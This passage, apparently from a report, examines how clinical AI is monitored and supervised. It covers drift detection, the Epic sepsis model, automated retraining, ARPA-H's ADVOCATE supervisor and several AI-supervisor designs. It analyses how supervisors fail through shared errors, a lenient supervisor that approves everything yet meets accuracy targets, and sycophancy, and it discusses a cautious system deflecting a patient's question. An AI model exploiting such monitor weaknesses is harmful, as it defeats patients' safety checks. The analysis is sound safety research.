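The classifier's accuracy stayed almost the same when the pandemic began, although the images had plainly changed. Kore and colleagues concluded that tracking performance alone is a poor way to detect drift. The score correctly showed that the classifier could still detect the conditions it was designed for, but COVID-19 wasn't one of them. A hospital that monitored only the score would have had no warning that its patients now had a disease the classifier couldn't identify.

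Detection also depended heavily on how many images the detector had and on which patient features had changed. For example, if 5% of X-rays normally show a certain finding, a standard test needs about 480 images to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 8%, and about 3,900 to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 6%. A department that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need five days to collect enough images for the larger rise and nearly six weeks for the smaller one. A pandemic is close to the easiest kind of drift to detect, so detecting one is weak evidence that a monitor would notice a new scanner setting or a gradual change in referrals.

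### The Epic sepsis model

Outside researchers, rather than a monitor, exposed the best-known failure of a clinical AI in use. Hundreds of US hospitals were using a model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays.

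Wong and colleagues mainly measured the area under the curve, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan figure was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to assess about eight patients to find one. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given timely antibiotics.

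Drift may not explain the poor performance, because Wong and colleagues did not show that the model had once worked better at Michigan. If it was this poor from the first day, a CUSUM chart set to detect a decline from the local starting point would have raised no alarm for years. A hospital can discover such a failure only by comparing the AI with a reference standard on its own patients, preferably before launch. The Michigan comparison was published 20 months after the last hospital stay in the data, so other hospitals learned of the result late.

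Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, examines the Epic sepsis model as one of several documented cases of an "accountability vacuum". Agyei uses the term for situations where laws may well apply, but nobody has clearly assigned the work of validating, monitoring and correcting a system, or nobody consistently does it. The developer, the hospitals that bought the model and the regulators could each assume that another party had checked it.

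Patients at Michigan had some protection when the sepsis model gave no alert, because a nurse or doctor might still notice that they were getting worse. An autonomous system would remove that protection.

### ReclAIm, which retrains the model it monitors

Finding a decline in performance is of little use unless somebody corrects it. *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) is a system of LLM agents designed to automate both steps for AI that classifies medical images. A main agent takes instructions in ordinary language and passes work to three others, which train models, compare their performance over time and fine-tune them (continue their training on newer examples).

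Tzanis and Klontzas had ReclAIm train 18 models on five public datasets. They used 60% of each dataset to develop the models, 20% to represent patients seen after release, and 20% for fine-tuning. ReclAIm retrained a model if any performance measure was more than 5% lower on the "later" patients than in the original test, which happened for 8 of the 18.

| Dataset | Size | How the "later" patients were chosen | Models retrained |
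|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, MRI | 3,064 slices from 233 patients | At random | 3 |
| COVID-19, chest CT | 4,173 slices from 210 patients | At random | 1 |
| Lung nodules, chest CT | 1,633 scans | At random | 1 |
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 5,645 images | At random | 1 |
| Enlarged heart, chest X-ray | 35,436 images | By date | 2 |

Fine-tuning brought some models close to their original performance. One model that sorted X-rays into "enlarged heart" and "no finding" had started to favour one answer, recognising 40.6% fewer of the images in one class than it had in testing and 20.3% more of those in the other. After fine-tuning, every measure was within about 2% of its original value. Another model for the same task improved only slightly, with its largest shortfall shrinking from 5.1% to 3.9%. The largest drop was on the COVID-19 scans, where the share of one class that a model recognised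 fell from 92% to under 18%. Fine-tuning restored it almost to its original level.

The column on how the later patients were chosen matters more than the repairs. Six of the eight declines occurred in datasets that Tzanis and Klontzas split at random, so the "later" patients came from the same population as the earlier ones and there was no drift. They acknowledge this and describe these experiments mainly as a demonstration that the workflow runs.

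Chance alone can produce a 5% drop. Suppose a model recognises 90% of sick patients, and each subset contains 100 of them. The measured share will fall by more than 5% about one time in seven even if the model and the patients are unchanged. ReclAIm reacts to a drop in any of several measures, which makes a false alarm more likely. The fall on the COVID-19 scans would be too big to be due to chance if the images were independent, but many were slices from the same patient, and the model itself may have been unstable.

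A system that retrains whenever a number drops will therefore replace some models that had nothing wrong with them. The new version may be worse, because fine-tuning can make a model lose abilities it had before. Tzanis and Klontzas did not directly test for this. Each new version also has no safety record of its own.

ReclAIm shows that computing time is a minor obstacle. A monitoring check took about 20 seconds per model, and fine-tuning took about five minutes. Getting the correct answers is a bigger obstacle, because ReclAIm needs one for every image it checks and hospitals often get them late or never. ReclAIm can run from start to finish without a person, but Tzanis and Klontzas want people to approve each update, which could take much longer than the fine-tuning.

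### What stored data leave out

A retrospective test runs old records through a monitor and can show whether it would have raised an alarm, and after how many cases. The test leaves out several factors that determine whether patients are safe.

In a test on recorded hospital data, the labels are already available, whereas a live service might wait weeks for them. The researchers usually know when the change began, or created it themselves. No one has to interrupt a clinic to investigate a false alarm or decide whether to switch the AI off on a Friday evening. The AI also has no effect on treatment in the test, but in live use its decisions change the outcomes used to monitor it.

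*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* recently tested a platform for monitoring radiology AI from outside vendors at two sites of Britain's National Health Service. The platform ran successfully, but in simulated clinical settings rather than live use. It is federated, meaning that each hospital processes its own data and shares only the results. It tracks the incoming images, the AI's outputs and how often the radiologist agrees with the AI. The agreement rate is hard to interpret, because 99% agreement could mean that the AI is excellent or that radiologists have stopped looking carefully. This rate also could not be measured for an AI that acts alone.

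Trials of MedLog, the proposed common log for medical AI, did involve working deployments. Besides the intensive care unit in Bern, Noori and colleagues used it in three other places:

| Place | What the AI did | Days | Patients | Log entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of deterioration in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Tracked tetanus from wearable sensors | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
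| San Diego | Prepared reports on the quality of sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicted whether patients would attend appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

In the New York log, predictions became less accurate during severe weather, a drop that a test on data pooled over a year could easily hide. Retraining the model on a week of snowstorms might make it worse once the snow melted, so the sensible, if unusual, response is to ignore its predictions for a few days.

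In Bern, laboratory testing increased after the AI's alerts. This may have helped patients, but it also changed the data that the AI received next. The model gave falsely reassuring scores when a patient's last blood test was old, so an alert that prompts a new test partly corrects this weakness, but only for patients who trigger an alert.

These trials are good evidence of how the AI behaved, but much weaker evidence on whether logging prevents harm. Three were small, the largest concerned missed appointments, and none compared a monitored service with an unmonitored one. MedLog records outcomes only when a hospital can link them to the AI's output. Most hospitals don't have anything like it yet. Noori and colleagues note that there is no widely adopted standard for recording each use of AI in clinical care, although at least 377 US health systems and providers had tried or adopted generative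 AI tools by May 2025.

The wider literature has the same gaps. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, found 39 relevant sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it gave little advice on which measures or statistical methods to use. A more recent review of reviews, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, also found limited mature evidence from systems in routine care.

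### How many tools and hospitals have monitoring

The most quoted figure on this subject is 9%, which Dolin and colleagues cite as the share of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that have a post-deployment surveillance plan. It matches a narrower result in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024), which covered 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. The approval documents for 9.0% of these devices contained a prospective study for surveillance after the device went on sale.

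The figure measures what companies disclosed at approval, so it does not show that 91% of devices have no monitoring. A manufacturer may monitor a device without mentioning it in a public summary, and another may announce a study and never finish it. Still, a hospital choosing a product usually has only the public documents and what the salesperson says.

Monitoring also requires a baseline, which rarely exists for patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. For nearly all the others, a hospital that saw a disappointing result could not tell whether the device had become worse or had never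 helped.

Survey results are more encouraging. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 national survey. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% said they had evaluated models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% said they had done so for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to have done these evaluations.

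The next year's results were higher. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024* (2025), the federal office for health information technology reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. About four in five of those hospitals said they evaluated it for accuracy, and a similar share reported some evaluation or monitoring after launch.

These results are hard to reconcile with *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which judges that most deployed radiology AI lacks robust performance monitoring. This is probably partly because the two describe different things. A hospital can truthfully report an evaluation after launch if an analyst compared predictions with outcomes once, six months after launch. That check would have caught the problem with the Epic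 sepsis model, but not a fault that an update introduced in month seven. The surveys also rely on hospitals' self-reports and cover predictive models, most of which advise clinicians, so they are poor evidence about the monitoring of LLMs that take actions themselves.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports a bleaker result from a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. This finding does not support Yesil's stronger claim that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", because articles about new clinical software often stop at the launch, and a hospital may have an oversight committee that the article doesn't mention. Twelve studies is also a small sample compared with the 2,425 hospitals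 in the 2023 survey.

The finding counts against one version of the argument for autonomy. If monitoring is the condition for removing per-case review, a regulator needs to know who will examine the AI's decisions and what they will do about bad ones. A study that leaves this out can't serve as a precedent, however accurate the AI was.

### Adverse-event reports and recalls

When a hospital's own monitoring misses a fault, the national safety net is the FDA's reporting system, through which manufacturers, hospitals and patients can report injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Reports about AI-enabled devices often lack important facts. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley and colleagues read 429 such reports. They judged that 108 possibly involved the AI and that another 148 contained too little information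 to tell.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined reports for about 950 devices and concluded that the existing reporting system is inadequate for assessing their safety. The system suits failures that someone in the room can see, such as a pump stopping or a wire breaking. If an AI overlooks a tumour, the doctor who finds the cancer a year later may never learn that software read the earlier scan. Similarly, a doctor treating the man whose potassium rises after an automatic renewal may never learn that software renewed his prescription. A low number of reports is therefore almost no evidence that an autonomous system is safe.

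Recalls are a more reliable record, because a manufacturer or the FDA has confirmed that something needed correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found 182 recalls among 950 devices. They involved 60 devices (about 6%), an average of about three each. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

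The last figure suggests that audits should be heaviest in the first months, as in Utah's pilot. It needs some caution, though, because the number of AI devices has grown quickly, and one that the FDA authorised in 2023 had little time to be recalled late. Recalls also show only when a company acted, not how many patients the fault had affected by then. We would need that number to judge whether monitoring could replace a clinician.

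### VAMOS at Vanderbilt

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee has one of the best-described hospital monitoring programmes. It grew out of research on models that lose accuracy as patients and medical practice change. Such models were usually updated on a fixed schedule, which Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) described as inefficient and sometimes harmful. Its researchers built a system that compared each prediction with the outcome once it was known and alerted technical staff when performance deteriorated.

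Peter Embi, a professor of biomedical informatics at Vanderbilt, wanted to monitor algorithms the way drug safety specialists monitor medicines, and called this "algorithmovigilance". Embi (2024) described the resulting Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System (VAMOS) to a federal advisory committee as a combination of working processes and dashboards. The processes matter at least as much as the dashboards, because people have to investigate the problems that dashboards show.

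The hospital designed VAMOS with the people who would use it. Salwei, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*, held nine design sessions with clinicians, managers and technical experts, built a working version, and then interviewed eight people about it. Users wanted an overview of performance with summaries they could expand, and a separate page for each model. A prominent remaining difficulty was how to support teams scattered across a large health system who all have to follow and respond to the same problem. The researchers didn't measure whether users noticed failures sooner with VAMOS.

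By 2026, VAMOS stood for Vigilant AI Monitoring Operations System. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* describes how it works. For each model, staff choose measures and set limits for acceptable performance and safety. The measures include accuracy, drift, fairness between groups of patients, and how clinicians respond to the model's alerts. If a measure crosses its limit, teams can look for the cause, correct or update the model, notify its users, or pause it. Embi calls the current system "clearly at a 1.0 version".

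One of the models on the dashboard, Cornelius, predicts whether patients will return to hospital after discharge. The dashboard shows information in real time, but if Cornelius predicts readmission within 30 days, as such models commonly do, its accuracy can't be measured until a month after patients leave. Only the inputs, the scores and the clinicians' responses can be up to date.

Healthcare Innovation does not specify who has the authority to pause a model, give a timetable for reviewing the dashboard, or report a cost. These details may be minor for a tool that advises clinicians, but they are central for an AI that acts alone, because the harm that builds up after an alarm depends on how soon someone with authority sees the alarm.

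*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in use at Stanford Health Care for checking whether the software is running properly, whether it is still accurate, and whether it still benefits patients and clinicians. The monitoring plan for each system sets out which measures to track, when to review them, who must act if they change, and what that person should do. A hospital could test such a plan with a drill, planting a fault in a copy of the system and timing how long staff take to stop it.

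According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, some organisations divide responsibility for each model among a clinician who understands its use, a data scientist who can interpret its performance and an IT specialist who runs it. This combines the right skills, but a hospital still has to decide which of the three can switch the model off when the others are away.

The institute adds that most health systems lack the staff and money for comprehensive monitoring. Published costs are scarce. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, by Faust, Wilson and colleagues, reports that developing and installing a monitoring platform for one model at the Mayo Clinic took about six months. Audits also take clinicians' time. At five minutes a case, the roughly 500 audits needed to notice a doubled failure rate would take about 42 hours for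 a single model, and longer if each auditor has to open the laboratory record.

Vanderbilt, Stanford and Mayo are large academic centres with their own researchers. The places where advocates most want autonomous AI, such as rural counties without enough doctors, have far less to spend. Vanderbilt has responded by making VAMOS open source and starting a collaborative whose listed members include the health systems UCSF, OHSU and Mass General Brigham. Embi gives the example of another hospital that runs the same algorithm but has more Hispanic patients. That hospital might notice a problem in this group first, and Vanderbilt could then correct the algorithm before it had enough Hispanic patients of its own to detect the problem. Small clinics would gain even more from such warnings, provided they run the same version of the software and record its results in the same way. A common log like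 MedLog is meant to make those records consistent.

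## Designs for supervising a clinical AI with other models

Monitoring programmes like Vanderbilt's look for patterns across many cases, so some patients have already received the wrong treatment by the time a measure crosses its limit. An AI supervisor checks one case at a time, sometimes before the clinical AI's decision takes effect. A good enough supervisor could take over much of what clinicians do in per-case review.

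The US government is funding an attempt at this in heart failure, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs. Four classes of drug help, but clinicians must introduce them and raise the doses over months, checking blood pressure, kidney function and other laboratory values at each step. *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) reports that only about 1% of eligible patients in major registries were taking target doses of at least three of the four.

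Suppose an AI agent manages these drugs for a 72-year-old woman and proposes raising her daily spironolactone from 25 to 50 mg. Spironolactone and lisinopril can both raise potassium, and hers was already too high at her last blood test. Whether a supervisor stops the increase depends on four design choices.

### Four design choices

A supervisor can check an agent's action before or after the agent carries it out. Checking beforehand can prevent the harm altogether, but the agent has to wait. A later check can take longer, and may still be in time if somebody can reverse the action. For example, a patient may not collect her tablets for hours, so a warning ten minutes after the agent sends the prescription is nearly as good as one before. But if the agent tells her that her chest pain can wait until Monday, a warning ten minutes later may be too late.

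A clinical AI can be supervised by fixed rules or by another model. A fixed rule might forbid any increase in spironolactone when the last potassium result was above 5.0 millimoles per litre. It gives the same answer every time, and a cardiologist can read it and object to it. But it covers only situations that its writers foresaw, and it works only if the potassium result is recorded as a number in the right field. An LLM can use a nurse's note that the patient fainted after her last dose increase, but it may give a different answer for the same note on another day.

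**Information available to the supervisor.** A supervisor that reads only the agent's summary inherits any mistakes in it. One that reads the whole conversation can detect when the agent misunderstood the patient, and one with access to laboratory records can look up results such as the patient's potassium level.

**Flagging or blocking.** A supervisor can either flag an action, which warns a clinician while the action goes ahead, or block it until someone decides. Blocking does more good than flagging when the supervisor is right, but more harm when it is wrong. If the woman's legs are swelling and the agent correctly proposes more of the drug that removes fluid, a mistaken block on Friday evening could leave her untreated all weekend.

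### ADVOCATE's three competing agents

ADVOCATE is a heart-failure programme run by the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal agency that funds ambitious medical research. ARPA-H wants an AI agent that talks to patients around the clock and changes their prescriptions, and a separate AI that supervises the agent. The call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), says the supervisor's overarching goal is to "get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians approve a model's outputs before treatment. This would be a move from A2 to A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. The *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* states a preference for more automation in both the agent and the supervisor.

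The main argument for the programme is access to care, since nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that AI could help physicians reach more patients, but that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns.

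Three companies are competing to build the agent, and ARPA-H describes a different design for each. In UpDoc's design, an LLM talks to the patient and can propose an action, such as the higher dose of spironolactone, but cannot authorize it. A rules system built by clinicians checks the proposal against approved protocols, and the action goes ahead only if it complies. A patient who talks the LLM into proposing a higher dose therefore still cannot get one that the protocols forbid. But the rules system can approve the wrong action if it receives wrong facts. For example, if the LLM reports a normal potassium result from an old letter as current, the system will approve the increase.

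Atman Health gives its rules a larger role. Its LLM reads records and handles conversation, while a separate engine makes the clinical decisions using more than 9,000 explicit criteria and 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses. Atman's co-founder Rahul Deo told Hodson that, before a system decides alone, a physician must be able to ask what it checked and whether it gives the same answer every time. Tempus AI is extending its patient app, Olivia, to monitor patients continuously and analyze their data more deeply when it detects a meaningful change.

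UpDoc's rules supervise the agent from within, checking every action before the agent takes it. The company that profits from the agent also maintains the rules, which is one reason to want an outside supervisor as well.

### Stanford's three-stage supervisor

ARPA-H requires the outside supervisor to evaluate what the patient tells the agent and what the agent does in response. It must assess how urgent the case is, whether the agent is accurate, how uncertain its reasoning is, and the risk of acting or failing to act. It then lets the action proceed or sends it to a clinician. If the agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisor must be able to trigger a hard stop and put the agent into a "safe mode". ARPA-H also wants the supervisor to work for other diseases and with other companies' agents. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages ADVOCATE, told Fierce Healthcare that the supervisor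 would be harder to build than the agent.

Stanford University is the only team building one. Its design has three stages, each using more computing power than the one before:

1. An outlier filter looks for outputs that differ from the usual ones.
2. Rule-based screening looks for outputs that break explicit rules.
3. A "deep-research" auditing agent investigates the output and writes a reason for its verdict on each claim, which a person can inspect.

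ARPA-H gives only this outline, but the spironolactone example suggests how the stages might complement each other. Doubling the dose is common, so an outlier filter would probably not flag it. A rule about potassium would stop it. Now suppose the woman's potassium is normal, but an emergency doctor took her off spironolactone last week and recorded this only in a letter. There may be no rule for that situation, but an auditing agent that checks the claim "she currently takes 25 mg" against her records could find the letter.

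This works only if the case reaches the auditing agent. If the cheaper stages determine which outputs go further, an error that looks ordinary and breaks no rule will never reach the stage most likely to catch it. Sending the auditing agent a random sample of ordinary-looking outputs would show how often this happens, but it wouldn't protect patients outside the sample.

Speed is another difficulty. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to respond in under a second by the end of the second year, but an AI that searches and reads many documents usually takes minutes. The auditing agent could delay a dose change that long without harming anyone, but in a live conversation about chest pain, it would probably have to judge the answer after the patient had received it.

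A supervisor might also meet ARPA-H's accuracy target without catching any errors. By the end of the second year, the supervisor should score above 95% on its "ability to ascertain accuracy" of the agent, while the agent's serious error rate should be below 3%. If the first figure means the share of decisions the supervisor judges correctly, a supervisor that approved everything would score at least 97%. Separate targets for sensitivity and specificity would prevent such a supervisor from passing.

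### How ADVOCATE will test the agents and their supervisor

UpDoc (2026) announced its selection for ADVOCATE on 9 September 2026. The program has $62.7 million for four years, of which ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million in the first year. UpDoc's share is up to $9.2 million (Pennic, 2026, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*). The companies building agents must submit them to the FDA within 24 months of their contracts, or by about September 2028 if the contracts date from the announcement.

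The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the technology as an outside evaluator. The call for proposals schedules two rounds of testing, and ARPA-H will use the results to help decide which teams continue. The first round begins after nine months and uses simulated patients. The second begins after 21 months. People will use the agents in that round, and the evaluators will compare the results with those of cardiologists. The evaluators will also test unusual cases to find the systems' limits. These tests come before wide use, so they can't show how the supervisor performs after a year of software updates and new patients.

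Two groups of health systems will test the agents in practice. Duke University's group covers five health systems and rural sites, with two brands of electronic records. Kaiser Permanente offers 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics, where ARPA-H expects "shadow-mode" deployments followed by randomised trials. In shadow mode, the AI makes decisions about real patients, but nobody acts on its decisions. The researchers can compare them with the clinicians' decisions and count the supervisor's alarms without endangering anyone, but they can't see what would have happened to a patient if someone had acted on the AI's decisions.

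Kaiser Permanente, which will receive up to $16 million over three years, plans to proceed more cautiously than ARPA-H's language about autonomy suggests. Its researchers will first test agents on existing records, then introduce those that suggest suitable treatments into care, where cardiologists will oversee them. After a pilot, a randomised trial will enrol about 2,500 patients. Half of the patients and their physicians will have the agent's help with treatment decisions, and the other patients will receive routine care.

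A trial of that size could detect a substantial benefit, such as a fall in hospital admissions from 20% to 15%. But if physicians still make the decisions, it will test an AI adviser, at about A1 or A2. A good result would be encouraging, but it would not show that Stanford's supervisor could replace those physicians. Showing that would require a further comparison in which the agent acts alone under the supervisor for some patients and under per-case review for others.

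### ClinGuard, CareGuardAI and Tiered Agentic Oversight

Three published designs combine the four choices in other ways. All are proofs of concept, and none has supervised live care.

*ClinGuard* relies on fixed rules and checks every action beforehand. It concerns the coordination of care, such as moving a patient from hospital to a nursing facility. The LLM that coordinates the move has no power to act. It submits a structured proposal, and ClinGuard checks this against a frozen copy of the patient's information, so that nobody can later change the facts behind the decision. The proposal has to pass five gates:

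1. Does the agent have permission to see this information and take this action?
2. Does every claim have a source?
3. Do the care pathway and the hospital's policies allow the action?
4. Is the plan complete and consistent?
5. How risky is it, which person is responsible, and who must sign it off?

ClinGuard then approves the proposal, returns it for revision, vetoes it or escalates it to a person. Where possible, the rules replace vague clinical terms with measurements. "Unstable circulation", for example, might be defined as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. If software has to interpret free text and its confidence in the interpretation is low, the proposal cannot be approved automatically.

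This strictness limits autonomy. ClinGuard allows independent action only on low-risk administrative tasks and leaves high-risk clinical orders as drafts for a clinician to sign, so it would probably not let an agent change the woman's spironolactone. Its developers have run it only on past and artificial records. It approved no proposals in their bench tests, partly because the records lacked forms that the rules required. A hospital with incomplete records could have the same problem. A randomised trial is planned at Duke but has not started.

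Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026), in *CareGuardAI*, use models to check answers to patients' questions:

1. A small language model sorts the question into one of six risk categories and looks for signs of vulnerability, such as pregnancy.
2. If important facts are missing, it asks the patient multiple-choice questions.
3. Fixed rules turn the results into instructions, such as "do not prescribe", for a larger model that drafts the answer.
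4. Two evaluators score the draft from 1 to 5, one for clinical danger and the other for invented or illogical claims.
5. If both scores are 2 or lower, the patient gets the answer. Otherwise, the larger model revises it up to three times, and the system blocks an answer that still fails.

The process takes about 14 seconds on average. The screening questions may be its most useful feature because they collect new evidence, while most supervisors only re-examine what the agent already has. A question about salt substitutes would have helped the man with the lisinopril renewal, if someone had thought to include it.

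One of Nasarian and colleagues' examples shows the drawback of caution. A woman who is six months pregnant asks if she can take aspirin. Doctors recommend low doses for some women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. CareGuardAI tells her that aspirin has uses and risks, and refers her to her obstetrician or midwife. This is sensible for a chatbot, but an agent that refers every difficult question to a clinician isn't autonomous, and the referral doesn't help much if there is no obstetrician nearby. A supervisor that penalises only dangerous statements will encourage such answers, so ARPA-H is right to count the risk of inaction. Nasarian and colleagues tested CareGuardAI only on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and its main safety rates depend on its own evaluators' scores.

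*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) imitates the hierarchy of a hospital. One LLM chooses medical roles that suit the case, such as nurse, physician or cardiologist, and another assigns them to three tiers. Each role is an LLM agent that rates the risk from low to critical, gives its confidence from 0 to 1, explains its reasoning and recommends whether to escalate. A single recommendation to escalate can send the case up, but the next tier may send it back with comments. A final agent weighs all the opinions.

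The system can also refer a case to a human. Kim and colleagues found that it often did so when its agents were very confident but rated the risk as high or critical. This partly answers Goodman and Morgan's objection that AI is bad at recognising when it needs help, because high risk can trigger a referral even when the AI is confident. The safeguard fails when the agents misjudge the risk.

A case that the lowest tier passes never reaches the specialists. In Kim and colleagues' tests, removing the lowest tier harmed safety most, and putting the strongest models there worked nearly as well as using them everywhere. Developers of staged supervisors probably shouldn't save money on the early stages. The tests used benchmarks and a small study with clinicians, and the system mostly assessed written cases rather than supervising an agent that was treating patients.

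| Design | When it checks | Method | Evidence | Power | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDoc's rules | Before each action | Rules | Proposed action, approved protocols | Block | In development |
| Stanford's supervisor | Before an action where possible | Both | Patient's messages, agent's outputs, health records | Hold for a clinician; stop the agent | In development |
| ClinGuard | Before each action | Mainly rules | Frozen patient information, hospital policies | Return, veto or escalate | Proof of concept |
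| CareGuardAI | Before and after drafting each answer | Mainly models | Question, screening answers, draft | Revise or block | Proof of concept |
| Tiered Agentic Oversight | Before the final assessment | Models | Written case, other agents' opinions | Escalate | Proof of concept |

### What a supervisor does with 100 serious errors

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are serious errors. A supervising model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity can hold any decision for a clinician. It catches 90 errors and misses 10. It also holds 5% of the 9,900 correct decisions, producing 495 false alarms. Clinicians therefore receive 585 cases, of which about 15% are serious errors.

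This is an efficient use of their time. At five minutes a case, reviewing all 10,000 decisions would take 833 hours, while reviewing the 585 alarms would take 49. A random audit of 1,000 decisions would take 83 hours and find only about ten errors, all after the fact. The supervising model can also run at night, and fatigue and time pressure don't affect it.

So many false alarms could also make the clinicians careless. If they dismiss 10% of the real alarms, another nine errors will reach patients, bringing the total to 19. A small gain in specificity can make a large difference. Raising it to 99% would cut the false alarms to 99 and make nearly half of all alarms real.

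The obvious way to catch the 10 missed errors is to add a second supervisor. Suppose it also misses 10% of errors. If its mistakes are independent of the first supervisor's, it misses one of the 10, and that error reaches a patient. All 10 still get through if the two supervisors always miss the same errors.

| Arrangement | Errors that get through | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 10 | 495 |
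| Two with independent mistakes; either can stop a decision | 1 | 965 |
| Two with identical mistakes; either can stop a decision | 10 | 495 |
| Two with independent mistakes; both must object | 19 | 25 |

Independent supervisors catch more errors but give clinicians almost twice as many false alarms. Requiring both supervisors to object nearly eliminates false alarms but lets through 19 errors. A hospital could use the arrangement that catches more errors for dose changes and the one with fewer false alarms for appointment reminders.

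Real pairs will usually fall between the two extremes. If each supervisor misses a share *m* of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is *r* (0 for independent, 1 for identical), the share that both miss is:

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.3, this comes to 3.7%, so about four of the 100 errors get through. A modest correlation nearly quadruples the number expected under independence.

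### Shared errors

Shared errors are mistakes that two models make on the same cases, so neither can catch the other's. They can affect two supervisors, or an agent and its only supervisor. If an agent and its supervisor have both learned that an unsafe drug combination is safe, the agent will prescribe it and the supervisor will approve it. A supervisor that catches 90% of errors invented by testers may therefore catch far fewer of the errors made by an agent that resembles it.

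ARPA-H requires teams to develop and train the supervisor independently of the agent, partly to reduce "AI sycophancy", in which a model agrees too readily. This should help, but the supervisor and agent could still make the same mistakes. The call for proposals excludes building a large general-purpose model from scratch, so each team starts with an existing one, and two teams could choose the same one. Both also use records from the same health systems, so a mistake common in those records could affect both.

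Assigning models different medical roles is a weaker safeguard. In the main tests of Tiered Agentic Oversight, the same LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, played the different roles. Telling a model to act as a cardiologist may direct its attention to the heart, but it doesn't add knowledge of cardiology. CareGuardAI does better by drafting answers with one company's model and evaluating them with another's, but its two evaluators are copies of the same small model.

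A check that uses a different method can catch errors that two LLMs share. A rule that compares a potassium result with a limit isn't affected by a fluent explanation of why the limit doesn't matter. But if the result in the record belongs to another patient, both the rule and the LLM will be wrong.

Supervising models need new evidence to catch errors caused by facts missing from every record they can read. Suppose that 40 of the agent's 100 errors have this cause, and that each supervisor catches 90% of the other 60. One supervisor misses 46 errors. Adding a second, whose misses among those 60 are independent of the first's, reduces this to about 41. Even ten supervisors would miss the 40 errors caused by missing facts. A new blood test, a pharmacy's record of what the patient collected, or a call from a nurse could catch some of them, so a hospital might do better to spend money on these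 than on another model.

### Who checks the supervisor

In the example, the supervisor passes 9,415 decisions, of which 10 are serious errors, or about one in 940. Suppose an update reduces its sensitivity from 90% to 80%, so that 20 errors get through instead of 10. The CUSUM chart described earlier typically needs about 20 errors to detect a doubling. To find that many, clinicians would have to audit roughly 9,400 of the passed decisions, which is almost as much work as reviewing every decision.

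The supervisor's own reports won't reveal the problem, as with an LLM judge that has become too lenient. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to keep audit logs and send data to regulators, but any errors it misses will appear in those logs as safe decisions. If another AI checks the supervisor, someone still has to establish whether that AI misses errors too.

ARPA-H wants both the agent and the supervisor to learn from clinicians' feedback, but this could make matters worse. Clinicians mostly see the cases that the supervisor sends them, so they will correct its 495 false alarms but not the 10 errors it missed. Unless developers also train it on missed errors found in audits, the supervisor may learn to raise fewer correct alarms as well as fewer false ones. Learning from the same clinicians could also make the agent and supervisor more alike.

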